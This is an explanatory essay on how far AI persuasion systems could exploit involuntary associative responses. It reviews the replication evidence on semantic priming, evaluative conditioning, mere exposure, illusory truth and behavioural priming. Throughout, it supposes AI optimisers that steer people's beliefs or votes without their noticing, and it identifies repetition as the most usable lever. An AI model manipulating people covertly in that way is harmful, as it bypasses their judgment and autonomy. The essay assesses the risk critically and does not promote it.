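# How much AI persuasion systems can exploit involuntary associative responses

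## What are involuntary associative responses, and how could AI exploit them?

An involuntary associative response is a thought, feeling or bodily reaction that a word, picture or colour triggers through memory, without the person choosing it. Advertisers have long tried to use such responses. AI systems can now write, test and revise persuasive messages far faster than any advertising agency, which raises the question of whether they could use these responses to change what people believe, choose or do.

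The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), opened a chapter on associative memory by printing the words "Bananas" and "Vomit" side by side. Good Medicine's *Our minds work associatively* (2012), a post on a psychotherapy site, quotes his account of the reader's response: "You did not will it and you could not stop it." Unpleasant images and memories come to mind, the face twists slightly, the heart speeds up and the hair on the arms rises a little. The reader forms a sketchy story in which the bananas caused the sickness, and finds bananas less appealing for a while. The reader is also, for a short time, unusually quick to recognise related words such as "nausea", "stink", "yellow" and "fruit".

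Nobody measured readers' reactions to that demonstration, but most people will recognise at least a flicker of disgust. Hardly anyone concludes that bananas are dangerous, and Kahneman assures readers that the aversion will pass. On Kahneman's account, fast automatic thinking produces impressions and impulses, which become beliefs and voluntary actions only when people accept them through slower, deliberate thinking. Worryingly, Kahneman thought that people adopt their first impressions with little or no change most of the time.

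The example depends on an automatic association, a link in memory by which one word, picture or colour unintentionally brings another idea or feeling to mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* gives salt and pepper as the standard case, and distinguishes associations from beliefs. Someone who associates green with toucans thinks of one when they think of the other, but they need not believe that any toucan is green. Experience builds the link, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* compares it to a footpath that becomes a little firmer with each use.

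Giving people a reason to drop an association doesn't remove it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone offered $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper would still associate them. On the traditional theory, an association weakens only if the person repeatedly meets one item without the other or, where the link is to a good or bad feeling, repeatedly meets the item with the opposite feeling. Psychologists dispute how well either works. This persistence makes associations look like a tempting target for a persuader, but telling people something may shift their attitudes more than pairing does, even on tests that psychologists built to pick up associations. In experiments the encyclopedia describes, reading an evaluative statement changed people's implicit attitudes (the kind that psychologists infer from indirect tests) more than repeated pairings did.

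Priming is the effect of an earlier stimulus on the response to a later one. In a typical test, a person sees "mouse" and then decides as fast as possible whether a string of letters is a word. If the person recognises "cursor" faster than "toaster", "mouse" has primed "cursor". This is semantic priming, faster recognition of a word after a related one. Behavioural priming is the much bolder idea that an incidental cue changes unrelated overt behaviour, for instance that words about old age make people walk more slowly. A Belgian team could not reproduce that result in 2012, as the British Psychological Society's *I am certain psychology will see many more train wrecks* recounts.

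### What makes a response automatic

In a 1998 handbook chapter, the social psychologists Wegner and Bargh described four features of an automatic process. The person does not intend it, is not aware of it, spends little or no attention on it, and finds it hard to stop. Researchers in the 1970s assumed that these features occurred together, but later work showed that they do not "hang together in an all-or-none fashion".

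A response can be automatic in some ways but not in others. A practised driver steers with almost no effort, but means to drive and can brake at will. William James, the nineteenth-century psychologist, described a husband whose wife sends him upstairs to dress for dinner. His mind is on his day at work, and the guests arrive to find him asleep in his nightclothes. He didn't intend this or notice it happening, but he could have stopped at any button if he had been paying attention. In Kahneman's puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When people try to work out the price of the ball, "ten cents" comes to mind without intention or effort. They are aware of the thought, and a few seconds of checking would give them the right answer, five cents. More than half the students who tried the puzzle at Harvard, MIT and Princeton got it wrong.

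People may still be able to resist a response they did not intend. Wegner and Bargh conclude that deliberate control overrides automatic responses when the two conflict, provided the person has enough time and attention. They cite Patricia Devine's work on stereotypes, in which people could not stop a stereotype from coming to mind but could, if motivated, keep it out of their judgment of an individual. A persuader who relies on automatic responses would therefore do best with people who are hurried, distracted or indifferent.

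Some psychologists would go further and drop the division between automatic and deliberate thinking. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh argued that sorting mental processes into two types, each with a fixed set of features, lacks evidence and has held the science back. In a reply, *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues objected that current theorists had already rejected the version under attack. The dispute hardly matters for persuasion, since both sides accept that a process can have some of the four marks without the others. A claim that a message works "automatically" therefore needs to specify which marks it has.

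### What a person can fail to notice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people can be unaware of a stimulus that influenced them, of their own response, or of the connection between the two. Four kinds of unawareness matter for persuasion.

A person may not notice the stimulus. For example, a shop might scent the air so faintly that no customer consciously smells it. Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal when it is too brief, faint or subtle to perceive consciously. In the laboratory, they usually produce one by flashing words on a screen for a tenth of a second or less.

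A person may notice a stimulus without noticing its effect. W. W. Norton's *Automatic Versus Controlled Processing* describes an experiment in which researchers laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked shoppers to judge their quality. Shoppers were four times as likely to give the top rating to the last pair they examined as to the first. They were astonished when the researchers asked whether position had mattered.

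People can also fail to notice a persuader's aim, as when someone reads a newspaper article about pensions without realising that an investment firm paid for it. And people forget where their reasons came from. A man may tell his friends why the city needs a new stadium, having forgotten that he got the argument from the developer's leaflet.

Covert persuasion is influence that involves any of these. They need different defences. Labelling the pensions article "advertisement" reveals its aim, but a label does nothing for the stocking shoppers. Visible stimuli can also trigger associations, as Kahneman's two plainly printed words did. The European Union uses the word "subliminal" in one of its bans on AI practices, but strictly the word describes only an unnoticed stimulus.

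### From a reaction to a belief

Writers on manipulation often conflate four outcomes that experimenters measure in quite different ways. After reading Kahneman's word pair, "bananas" and "vomit", someone might recognise the word "yellow" a few hundredths of a second sooner, which is a change in a thought or a reaction time. They might also rate bananas lower, which is a change in liking. If they decided not to buy bananas that afternoon, that would be a choice. If they told a friend a month later that bananas make people ill, that would reveal a lasting belief.

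Each of these can happen without the next. A person who has come to dislike bananas may still buy them because of price, habit, or a child who wants them, and the dislike has probably worn off by the time they shop. A lasting belief requires more, because it has to persist despite whatever else the person knows and hears about bananas. An experiment that finds faster word recognition is good evidence about memory, but very weak evidence about shopping and even weaker evidence about politics.

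### What exploitation would need

An optimiser is any procedure that repeatedly changes a message or image to raise a measured response. A charity might email five versions of an appeal, see which brings in the most money, write five variations on that one and repeat the process. An AI system can do this with thousands of versions, and it can test them first on a proxy model, which is a computer model of human responses. Nobody has to understand why a version won. If an odd pairing of words raises donations through some association, the procedure may find that pairing, though it may just as well find a clearer explanation of where the money goes. The choice of measure also matters a great deal, because an optimiser that works from clicks will tend to produce clicks whether or not it changes anyone's beliefs.

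The case for expecting strong exploitation of associative responses then has four steps:

1. Some word, picture or colour reliably sets off the same response in the people who meet it.
2. That response changes a choice that matters, such as a vote or a large purchase.
3. An optimiser is able to find the stimulus.
4. The people affected cannot notice the influence, or cannot resist it if they do.

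If all four hold, an AI system could steer people while bypassing their judgment. But any one can fail even if the others hold.

Associative responses are unreliable across an audience when people's histories differ. The smell of a hospital may reassure a nurse and frighten a former patient. It could sway both of them about an operation without their noticing, and its effect would be easy to test, but the two reactions cancel out across a mixed audience. A system that knew which people would react in which way could avoid this problem, which is why personal data comes up so often in discussions of manipulation. Ordinary semantic priming is reliable but does not affect people's choices. The word "doctor" makes people recognise "nurse" faster, any researcher can find such pairs, and people cannot easily prevent the effect, but it does not change how they vote.

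The search can fail even where a powerful stimulus exists. For example, a phrase that a woman's late father used might still move her to sign almost anything. An optimiser without access to her memories would need a huge number of tries to find it, and people sign too few mortgages to allow that many. The remaining way exploitation can fail is that people resist the stimulus. A photograph of cake may be easy to find, tempt dieters reliably and sell a lot of cake, but a dieter who knows it tempts her can still avoid it by taking another street home.

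Weaker kinds of exploitation require only a small effect across many people. A message that changes one vote in five hundred could decide a close election, even though it is useless for controlling a particular person. AI systems can also persuade people with facts and arguments, so evidence that AI persuades is not enough to show that it exploits involuntary responses.

### How to read the experiments

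A made-up experiment shows how researchers express the size of an effect. Suppose 1,000 shoppers see an advertisement for juice, half of them with a plain background and half with a photograph of a sunlit orchard. On a scale from 0 to 100, the plain group rates the juice at 50 on average and the orchard group at 54. Ratings within each group have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 20 points. The standard deviation (SD) effect is the difference between the averages divided by that spread:

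(54 − 50) / 20 = 0.2 SD

Psychologists conventionally call this small. If the ratings follow the usual bell curve, the average person in the orchard group likes the juice more than about 58 percent of the plain group do. If the photograph had no effect, that figure would be 50 percent.

For purchases, percentage points are more natural. If 50 of the 500 people in the plain group buy the juice and 60 of the 500 in the orchard group do, the share rises from 10 to 12 percent, an effect of 2 percentage points. Someone selling advertising would probably call it a 20 percent increase, which is also correct.

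The experiment gives good evidence that the photograph affected liking, but almost none that it affected purchases. If the photograph did nothing, chance would produce a gap in liking this large less than once in 500 such experiments, but a gap in purchases this large about three times in ten. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 2-point rise in purchases, by the usual statistical standard, the researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group. An optimiser comparing a hundred photographs that carefully would need about 380,000 shoppers. Better testing schemes can reduce that number, and a proxy model can replace the shoppers altogether, though the results then depend on how well the model predicts their behaviour.

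Suppose twenty laboratories run the purchase experiment and the photograph has no effect. On average, one of them will still find a difference that is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If journals publish only that result, readers will believe in the orchard effect. This distortion, which arises when positive results are published more often than null ones, is called publication bias. Preregistration helps with a related problem, in which researchers measure liking, attention and sales and then report only whichever came out well. It requires them to file their hypothesis, sample size and analysis before they collect data. The most direct check on a published result is a close replication, which repeats the earlier method as exactly as practicable, preferably with many more people.

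Researchers are poor judges of which results will replicate. Early in their work together, Kahneman and Amos Tversky surveyed experts at a meeting of the Society of Mathematical Psychology, including the writers of two statistics textbooks. The experts greatly overestimated the chance that a finding would replicate even with a small sample. Kahneman later admitted that he had made the same mistake about the priming studies in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

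## Which automatic responses to words and pictures are well established?

Kahneman's mistake concerned behavioural priming, but some more modest findings about automatic responses have a much better replication record. *Priming of Social Distance* (2012) reports failures to reproduce behavioural priming results. It contrasts those results with the way the word "doctor" speeds up recognition of "nurse", an effect that researchers have directly replicated in hundreds of laboratories.

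Five effects have strong support:

- semantic priming
- Stroop interference, the trouble people have ignoring a written word
- evaluative conditioning, a change in liking for something after it has appeared with pleasant or unpleasant things
- mere exposure, a greater liking for things met before
- illusory truth, a greater belief in statements met before

The case for strong exploitation first requires a stimulus that reliably triggers the same response, and all five effects meet that requirement on average. But an effect that is reliable on average can be unreliable for a particular word or person, and the two most reliable effects do the least to change what people want or believe.

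### Semantic priming

The best-known explanation of semantic priming is spreading activation. On this account, memory is a network in which each concept is a node, and experience links the nodes. Reading "cat" activates the node for cats, and activation spreads along the links to neighbouring nodes, including the one for dogs. If "dog" appears next, its node is already partly active, so the reader recognises the word faster. A rival account treats concepts as sets of features. Cats and dogs share fur, a tail and four legs, so reading "cat" activates some of the features the reader needs to recognise "dog".

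*The semantic priming project* (Hutchison, Balota and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect on 1,661 words with 768 people at four American universities. Most participants took a lexical decision task, the kind of test in which "mouse" primes "cursor". A cross appeared for half a second, followed by a word in capitals for 150 milliseconds (ms). After a blank screen, a second string appeared in lower case and stayed until the person pressed a key for "word" or "non-word". The other participants read the second word aloud. The table gives average response times for words that followed either the word that most strongly calls them to mind or an unrelated word.

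| Task, and delay between the start of the two words | After an unrelated word | After a related word | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical decision, 200 ms | 687 ms | 658 ms | 29 ms |
| Lexical decision, 1,200 ms | 707 ms | 686 ms | 21 ms |
| Reading aloud, 200 ms | 550 ms | 541 ms | 9 ms |
| Reading aloud, 1,200 ms | 537 ms | 528 ms | 9 ms |

More weakly associated words gained 15 to 19 ms in lexical decision and only 3 or 4 ms in reading aloud.

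Some of this gain probably comes from deliberate strategies. *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming* (Mangat, Taikh and colleagues, 2026) reviews two that people may use. With about 300 ms or more between the words, they can guess the second word from the first. When deciding whether the second item is a real word, they can also check whether it is related to the first, because only a real word can be. People have less opportunity for such checking when they read the word aloud, which may be why the gain is smaller in that task.

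Nobody knows exactly how long the automatic part lasts. Mangat and colleagues describe a pair of experiments in which words related only in meaning primed each other when the next word came 200 ms after a response, but not when it came 1,750 ms after. However, people's guesses could have hidden a lingering effect at the longer delay.

The average effect replicates extremely well. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) reports results for 25,163 people in 19 languages from the Semantic Priming Across Many Languages (SPAML) project. People responded faster after related words, though the size of the effect varied by language.

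Individual word pairs are much less dependable. SPAML tested 1,000 pairs in each language, and *Priming is consistent but different across languages* (Buchanan, 2024) counted 14,170 of the 19,000 resulting pairs, about 75 percent, as showing priming. Chance alone would produce 50 percent if a pair counts whenever people respond even slightly faster to the related word. Only 32 pairs showed priming in every language, including "dog" and "cat", "garlic" and "onion", and "Romeo" and "Juliet". Their consistency is probably not due to chance, because only about four pairs would be expected to show priming in every language if each pair had the same 75 percent chance in each one.

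When researchers split the participants of the Semantic Priming Project into two halves and compared each pair's gain between them, the estimated reliability was about 0.3 at the short delay and 0.2 at the long one, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Mangat and colleagues also discuss another dataset, in which reliability was 0.70 with 240 participants but only 0.28 with 40. An optimiser that tested thousands of pairs on a few dozen people each and kept the highest-scoring ones would therefore mostly select pairs that had scored well by chance.

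Even if an AI system found the best pairs, a shopper who has just read "bread" might recognise the word "butter" on a packet only 29 ms sooner. The shopper has several seconds to choose, and the activation may well fade before they reach the shelf. More importantly, the lexical decision task has a right answer, and priming helps people reach it. In the American data, errors on closely associated words at the short delay fell from 5.0 to 3.3 percent. But recognising "butter" sooner doesn't give the shopper a reason to want it. Similarly, voters can already read both candidates' names, and marking a ballot 29 ms sooner doesn't change the vote. The word "bread" could still sell butter by reminding the shopper that they have run out of butter at home, but that is a conscious thought, and reaction times don't show how often it happens.

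A persuader can't quickly create new links of this kind either. In *Revisiting novel word semantic priming* (2024), people learned new words during the experiment. Familiar words primed their associates after a 450 ms delay, but the new words did not. Mangat and colleagues report that the new words did prime at 1,000 ms, when people had time to use them deliberately.

### Stroop interference

Stroop interference is the standard demonstration that people find it hard not to read a word they see, even when ignoring it would make their task easier. In 1935, the psychologist John Ridley Stroop found that students took an average of 63 seconds to name the colours of 100 solid squares, but 110 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 words that spelled out other colours, such as "red" printed in blue.

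Psychologists have repeated the Stroop experiment so often that they now use it as a routine measure of attention. Hutchison and colleagues gave a version to the people in their priming study. The average Stroop score in the lexical decision group was about 120 ms, four times the largest priming effect, with a standard deviation of 61 ms. A person with no interference, a score of zero, would therefore be about two standard deviations below the average, and few responses in psychology are this close to universal among people who can read.

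The effect is also very limited. It slows people's answers while the word is in view, but they still name the right colour most of the time and get faster with practice. A persuader can be nearly certain that a literate person who looks at a short slogan will read it, whether or not they want to, but that person can still disagree with it.

### Evaluative conditioning

Evaluative conditioning comes closer to what advertisers want. In a typical experiment, something neutral, such as an unfamiliar product, repeatedly appears next to something pleasant, such as a puppy, and people then rate how much they like the product. *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann et al., 2010) pooled over 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.52 SD. In the earlier juice example, that would be a rise of about 10 points out of 100. The true average may be lower if null results went unpublished.

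Pairing a product more often with something people like, such as a puppy, makes them like the product more, up to a point. Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) cite an experiment in which liking levelled off after about 20 pairings. The effect can outlast the session, but it weakens when people later see the product on its own.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people must notice the pairing for it to change their preferences. If they don't have to, a persuader could give people preferences whose source they couldn't trace. Those who think noticing is unnecessary most often cite evidence from the surveillance task, which the psychologists Michael Olson and Russell Fazio introduced in 2001. Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, repeated it with 1,478 people in 12 laboratories, using a procedure that Olson and Fazio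 approved.

Participants watched a stream of pictures and words, each on screen for a second and a half, and pressed the space bar whenever a particular Pokémon character appeared. Among the images they were supposed to ignore, a second Pokémon always appeared with something positive, such as the word "calming", and a third always appeared with something negative, such as "terrifying". Each of these two characters appeared 20 times over about eleven minutes. Participants then rated the characters and answered questions about whether they had noticed anything systematic.

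Earlier studies of this task had found an average preference of 0.20 SD for the character paired with positive words and pictures, among people who seemed not to have noticed the pairing. When Moran and colleagues corrected for publication bias, the figure fell to 0.07 SD, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The result of their own experiment depended on how they decided who had noticed. *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task* (Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data and added a stricter test.

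| Who counts as having noticed | Share left out | Preference among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| People who correctly described both pairings (Olson and Fazio's rule) | 8% | 0.12 SD |
| People who mentioned any systematic pairing | 31% | 0.05 SD |
| People whom any of four tests picked out | 54% | 0.00 SD |

Olson and Fazio regarded the first row as an unqualified replication. In support of this view, the first two results do not differ significantly from each other. Kurdi and colleagues replied that this comparison is misleading, because everyone in the second group is also in the first. The first group adds only the 333 people who had noticed something but described it incompletely or the wrong way round. Olson and Fazio's rule would count someone as unaware if they remembered that one Pokémon kept appearing with nasty words but said nothing about the other.

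The measures of whether participants noticed the pairings are poor. The second rule picked out between 15 and 74 percent of people, depending on the site, although all the sites used the same questions. Some participants may have noticed the pairings and forgotten them, or rushed their answers so they could leave. The strictest test probably excludes some people who were unaware, but it left 665, enough to detect an effect of 0.20 SD.

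Experiments can avoid this problem by preventing people from noticing the pairs. Researchers have flashed the pairs very briefly, shown them away from the centre of vision, or kept people busy with a second task. Kurdi and colleagues report that conditioning largely failed to appear under these conditions. Attention therefore strengthens conditioning, and an advertiser who hides the pleasant image or shows it to distracted people loses most of the benefit.

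Conditioning can still be covert, because a viewer may notice that a beer always appears on a sunny beach without realising that the beach is why they like the beer. Even people who know about the influence can't fully control it. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2014) told participants to stop the pairings from influencing their feelings. This reduced the effect on what people said they liked, but the effect still appeared in an indirect test based on reaction times.

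Effects on choice are harder to find. In 2008, Bryan Gibson paired Coke and Pepsi with pleasant and unpleasant words and images. People who already preferred one drink did not shift. The pairings changed the implicit attitudes of people with no preference, but changed which drink they picked only if they were busy remembering something else. So conditioning satisfies the first step for new or neutral things, when people are paying attention to the pairing. It is much weaker against a settled preference, and most voters have one between the main parties.

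### Mere exposure

People sometimes come to like a thing just because they have seen it before. In experiments published in 1968, Robert Zajonc showed students invented words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces up to 25 times each. The more often an item had appeared, the more favourably the students rated it. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of more than 200 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, equivalent to a difference in liking of roughly half a standard deviation.

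The effect can build up over months. In a 1992 study by Richard Moreland and Scott Beach, four women of similar appearance attended 0, 5, 10 or 15 classes of a university course without speaking to anyone. At the end of term, students who saw photographs of the women tended to find the more frequent visitors more attractive, though few students recognised any of them. With only four women, the result may depend partly on who they were, but it agrees with the laboratory work.

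Most of the gain in liking from repetition comes within the first 10 to 20 exposures. After that, liking levels off and may fall as people get bored. Matthew Montoya and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the literature and found that liking for pictures and other visual stimuli rose and then fell with repetition. If something is unpleasant to begin with, repetition can make it more unpleasant.

An optimiser set to maximise liking could learn to stop repeating a word or picture before people get bored with it. It could do little for a famous brand or a sitting president, because people have already seen them thousands of times. It would most likely help unknown products and obscure candidates, when people have almost no other information to base their choice on.

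### Illusory truth

Illusory truth is the only one of the five that changes belief directly. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements, some true and some false, on three occasions two weeks apart. The average rating of the 20 statements that appeared every time rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the others stayed about the same. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues put the average effect at 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

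Knowing the truth does not fully protect people from the effect of repetition. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) used statements such as "A sari is the name of the short pleated skirts worn by Scots." People rated a false statement as truer after reading it once before, even when they later showed that they knew the correct answer. Repetition raised their ratings but did not necessarily convince them that Scots wear saris, because a person can move from "definitely false" to "probably false" and still think the statement is false.

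The effect fades more slowly than priming does. Emma Henderson and colleagues (2021) tested the same people at four intervals after they first read a set of trivia statements. On a seven-point scale, repetition added 0.68 points within minutes and 0.14 points after a month. An increase that small would rarely change anyone's mind about a claim they had other reasons to doubt, but it might matter for a claim they had no way to judge, particularly if they kept hearing it.

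This is the strongest of the five candidates for political use, because it needs only repetition and works with ordinary, visible sentences. Its reliability for a given person is still modest, and most of the experiments used trivia and measured ratings rather than votes.

When Lena Nadarevic and André Aßfalg (2017) warned participants that repetition makes statements seem truer and asked them to avoid the effect, it shrank but did not disappear. Getting people to think about accuracy at the start works better. Nadia Brashier and colleagues (2020) asked participants to judge whether each statement was true when they first read it, and repetition then no longer made known falsehoods seem truer, even two days later. This protection depended on people already knowing the right answer, and few voters know it when they hear a new figure for the cost of a tax plan.

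## Do unnoticed cues change behaviour?

Behavioural priming would be far more useful to a persuader than any of those five effects. If a few stray words can make someone work harder or give less to charity, an AI system could change what a person does next by including those words in an ordinary conversation, without giving a reason or even mentioning the subject. Independent teams that repeated the priming experiments have almost always found no effect, although many psychologists believed for more than a decade that the original experiments had shown this kind of influence.

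### The walking-speed experiment

The idea became popular with *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (Bargh, Chen and Burrows, 1996). In its most famous experiment, students took what looked like a language test, in which they made sentences from sets of jumbled words. For half of the students, the sets contained words that Americans associate with old age. *Why Cognitive Sciences Do Not Prove That Free Will Is an Epiphenomenon* gives "wrinkles", "gray" and "Florida" as examples. The other students got neutral words such as "thirsty", "clean" and "private".

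As each student left, an assistant in the corridor secretly timed their walk. Students who had read the old-age words took about a second longer than the others to cover just under ten metres. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 60 students in all. When they questioned 19 students afterwards, only one seemed aware that the words might have had an influence. The proposed explanation was a chain of associations in which the words bring old people to mind, old people bring slowness to mind, and the thought of slowness makes the student walk more slowly.

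Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment in Brussels with 120 students. Hidden infrared sensors timed the walk. The tasks came in sealed envelopes so that the experimenters would not know who had received which words. In the original experiment, the assistant with the stopwatch did not know either, but the person who handed out the task may have. In Brussels, students who had read the old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39. The difference was well within chance and was the opposite of the predicted effect.

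Doyen and colleagues then tried to bring the effect back by changing what the experimenters believed. They recruited ten new experimenters and 50 new students. They told half the experimenters that the old-age words would slow people down, and the other half that the words would speed people up. The first student each experimenter tested was secretly an accomplice who behaved as the experimenter expected. This time the experimenters knew who had read which words. They also timed the students with a stopwatch, because the researchers had told them the sensors were unreliable.

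| What the experimenter expected | Timed by | After old-age words | After neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

Students who had read the old-age words actually walked more slowly when the experimenters expected them to. When the experimenters expected the students to walk faster, the experimenters' stopwatches showed a gain of more than half a second that the sensors did not record.

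Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words and the experimenter's behaviour both matter, because students who had read about old age did not walk faster when the experimenter expected them to. With only about a dozen students in each group, the evidence for that conclusion is weak. A simpler reading is that people respond to hints from the person in front of them, which is uncontroversial.

It is also doubtful that the words went fully unnoticed. In the first Brussels experiment, only four of the students who had read them said the sentences had to do with old people. But when the researchers showed the students four pictures of different kinds of people and asked which kind the task had been about, the students picked the elderly person more often than chance would predict. In the second experiment, the students who slowed down also tended to report walking more slowly than usual.

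### Money and professors

In 2006, Kathleen Vohs, Nicole Mead and Miranda Goode reported that subtle reminders of money made people work harder on difficult tasks and less willing to help others. A 2019 meta-analysis by Paul Lodder and colleagues pooled 246 such experiments and found an average effect of 0.31 SD. But Shanks and Vadillo (2021) point out in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* that 62 percent of the studies in that collection that weren't preregistered had positive results, compared with 11 percent of the preregistered ones. The average effect in the preregistered studies was 0.01 SD.

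One experiment suggested that a faint picture of banknotes in the background makes people more supportive of the existing social system. In 2014, the Many Labs project, a collaboration that repeated well-known experiments at many sites, tested this on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found that the banknotes made no difference.

Professor priming failed to replicate even more clearly. In 1998, Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that people who had been thinking about professors did 13 percent better on a trivia quiz than people who had been thinking about football hooligans. In *Priming Intelligent Behavior*, David Shanks and colleagues (2013) noted that the published effects averaged about one standard deviation, larger than many standard effects in cognitive psychology and very odd for a supposedly subtle influence. Their nine experiments, with 475 people, found no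 such effect. They also mention a failed replication from 2001 that became public only in 2012.

Michael O'Donnell and colleagues published a much larger test in 2018, using a procedure based on one from Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg's own follow-up studies. The main analysis covered 4,493 people in 23 laboratories. Those who thought about professors scored 0.14 percentage points higher than those who thought about hooligans, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

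Kahneman featured priming research prominently in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, where he told readers that "disbelief is not an option". In 2012, as failed replications began to appear, he sent an open letter to priming researchers. He warned them of a coming train wreck and urged them to set up a chain of laboratories that would repeat one another's experiments. *Gary Latham* (2026), a post on the Replicability-Index blog by the University of Toronto psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, reports that Bargh did not then produce a convincing demonstration and that many of the replications by other researchers failed.

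In 2017, Kahneman wrote, "I placed too much faith in underpowered studies." Such studies have too few participants for a good chance of detecting the effect being tested. If nearly all of them report finding it, unsuccessful results are probably missing from the record.

### Pooled studies against close replications

Two teams have since reviewed the evidence as a whole and reached opposite conclusions. Dai, Yang and colleagues, in *Priming Behavior* (2023), collected 862 effects from 351 studies in which an incidental word, picture or writing task came before some actual behaviour, such as eating, donating or solving puzzles. The average effect was 0.37 SD.

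Small studies in the collection tended to report larger effects than big ones, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results had not been published. Dai and colleagues tried several ways of correcting for this possible bias and got very different results.

| Method or assumption | Average effect |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.37 SD |
| Extend the trend across study sizes to a perfectly precise study, using a curve | 0.29 SD |
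| The same, using a straight line | 0.15 SD |
| Assume that most results reach print only if they are significant, in either direction | 0.27 SD |
| Assume that most results reach print only if they are significant in the predicted direction | 0.03 SD |
| Assume that significant results are 10,000 times as likely to reach print | 0.14 SD |
| Count only the 13 preregistered effects | 0.02 SD |

Dai and colleagues judged that priming is real, because most of the corrected averages are clearly above zero. They set aside the 0.03 figure because their collection includes negative effects, which they took to mean that the filter lets through significant results in both directions. I give that argument little weight, because nearly every researcher in this literature hopes for the predicted result.

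A few published negative effects don't show that researchers and journals are as willing to publish them as positive ones. But the 0.03 comes from assuming severe bias, not from estimating how much there was. The method also treats several effects from one study as if they were independent. Using a method without that flaw, Dai and colleagues still found a significant effect when they assumed severe bias towards predicted results. The corrections are therefore consistent with anything from almost no effect to a modest one.

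Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, counted only close replications and found 70, covering 49 published findings. The replications averaged 434 participants, compared with 63 in the original studies. Only 12 of the 70 (17 percent) found a significant effect in the original direction, and success depended heavily on who ran the study.

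| Who ran the replication | Replications | Successes | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team with at least one of the original authors | 18 | 12 | 0.40 SD |
| An independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.00 SD |

If behavioural priming did not exist, chance would produce one or two successes in 52 attempts on average, and about a quarter of the time it would produce none. The average for the independent teams also has a small margin of error, about 0.03 SD either way. Their results varied no more than chance would predict, so there is no sign that a few primes worked while most did not.

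More than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, so it seems unlikely that only the original authors had the skill to run these experiments well. The successful replications had a median of 60 participants, compared with 132 for the failed ones, and 11 of the 12 successful replications were not preregistered. Selective reporting would produce the same pattern, though these figures don't prove that it happened.

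A meta-analysis and a set of close replications can disagree because any publication bias in the pooled studies also biases the meta-analysis. Suppose exposure to words about old age does not slow people down, and many teams each test this on 60 people. With 30 people in each group, a difference has to exceed about 0.5 SD to be significant, so the few teams that find a significant slowdown by chance will all report an effect at least that large. If journals publish mainly those results, the meta-analysis will show a sizeable average effect. Adding more studies selected this way makes the average more precise but no more accurate. A close replication avoids this problem if the team publishes whatever it finds.

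Evidence from other areas of psychology favours the replications. Shanks and Vadillo describe how Amanda Kvarven and colleagues compared meta-analyses with large preregistered replications of the same effects. Every meta-analysis gave a larger effect than its matching replication, though statistical corrections narrowed the gap.

The two syntheses may also disagree simply because they cover different experiments. Independent teams had tested only 35 of the findings, and they may have picked ones they already doubted. Dai and colleagues add that replicators make choices too, and that journals may prefer a failed replication of a famous study to a successful one. That could explain some small failures, but it can't explain O'Donnell's result, because the journal had agreed to publish the study before anyone knew how it would come out.

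### Schimmack's critique and the goal defence

Schimmack criticised the meta-analysis in *Priming*, another Replicability-Index post, in August 2026. His main complaint is that a positive average does not identify any procedure that reliably works. The effects in the collection vary widely, and Dai and colleagues did not report the range of effects to expect in a new study. Their estimates of the variation imply that about 95 percent of true effects lie between −0.4 and 1.2 SD. If the effects follow a bell curve, nearly one in five would run opposite to the prediction, even before correcting for publication bias.

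He also objects that most of the studies do not test unnoticed influence. About 84 percent of the effects came from primes that people could see, and only 38 percent came from studies that questioned participants step by step about what they had noticed. Participants may take a visible word as an ordinary hint, or guess from it what the experimenter hopes to see. This objection matters for covert persuasion because people have a chance to resist an AI system's hints if they can recognise them.

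Schimmack's posts need some checking. In *Priming MAY Work*, a Replicability-Index post from January 2026 that relies heavily on ChatGPT, he gives one of the corrected averages as 0.025 SD, but that is the lower bound of the confidence interval, and the estimate is 0.15 SD.

Dai and colleagues already answered some of Schimmack's points in their 2023 paper. They argue that 13 preregistered effects are too few to settle anything, and that failures may reflect differences in method, place or participants. Schimmack calls this a double standard because it accepts successes that weren't preregistered but explains away preregistered failures. Dai and colleagues are right about the 13 effects, whose average could be as high as 0.24 SD given the margin of error. But the 52 independent replications had similar results, and there are enough of them to rule out an average effect of that size in the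 findings they tested.

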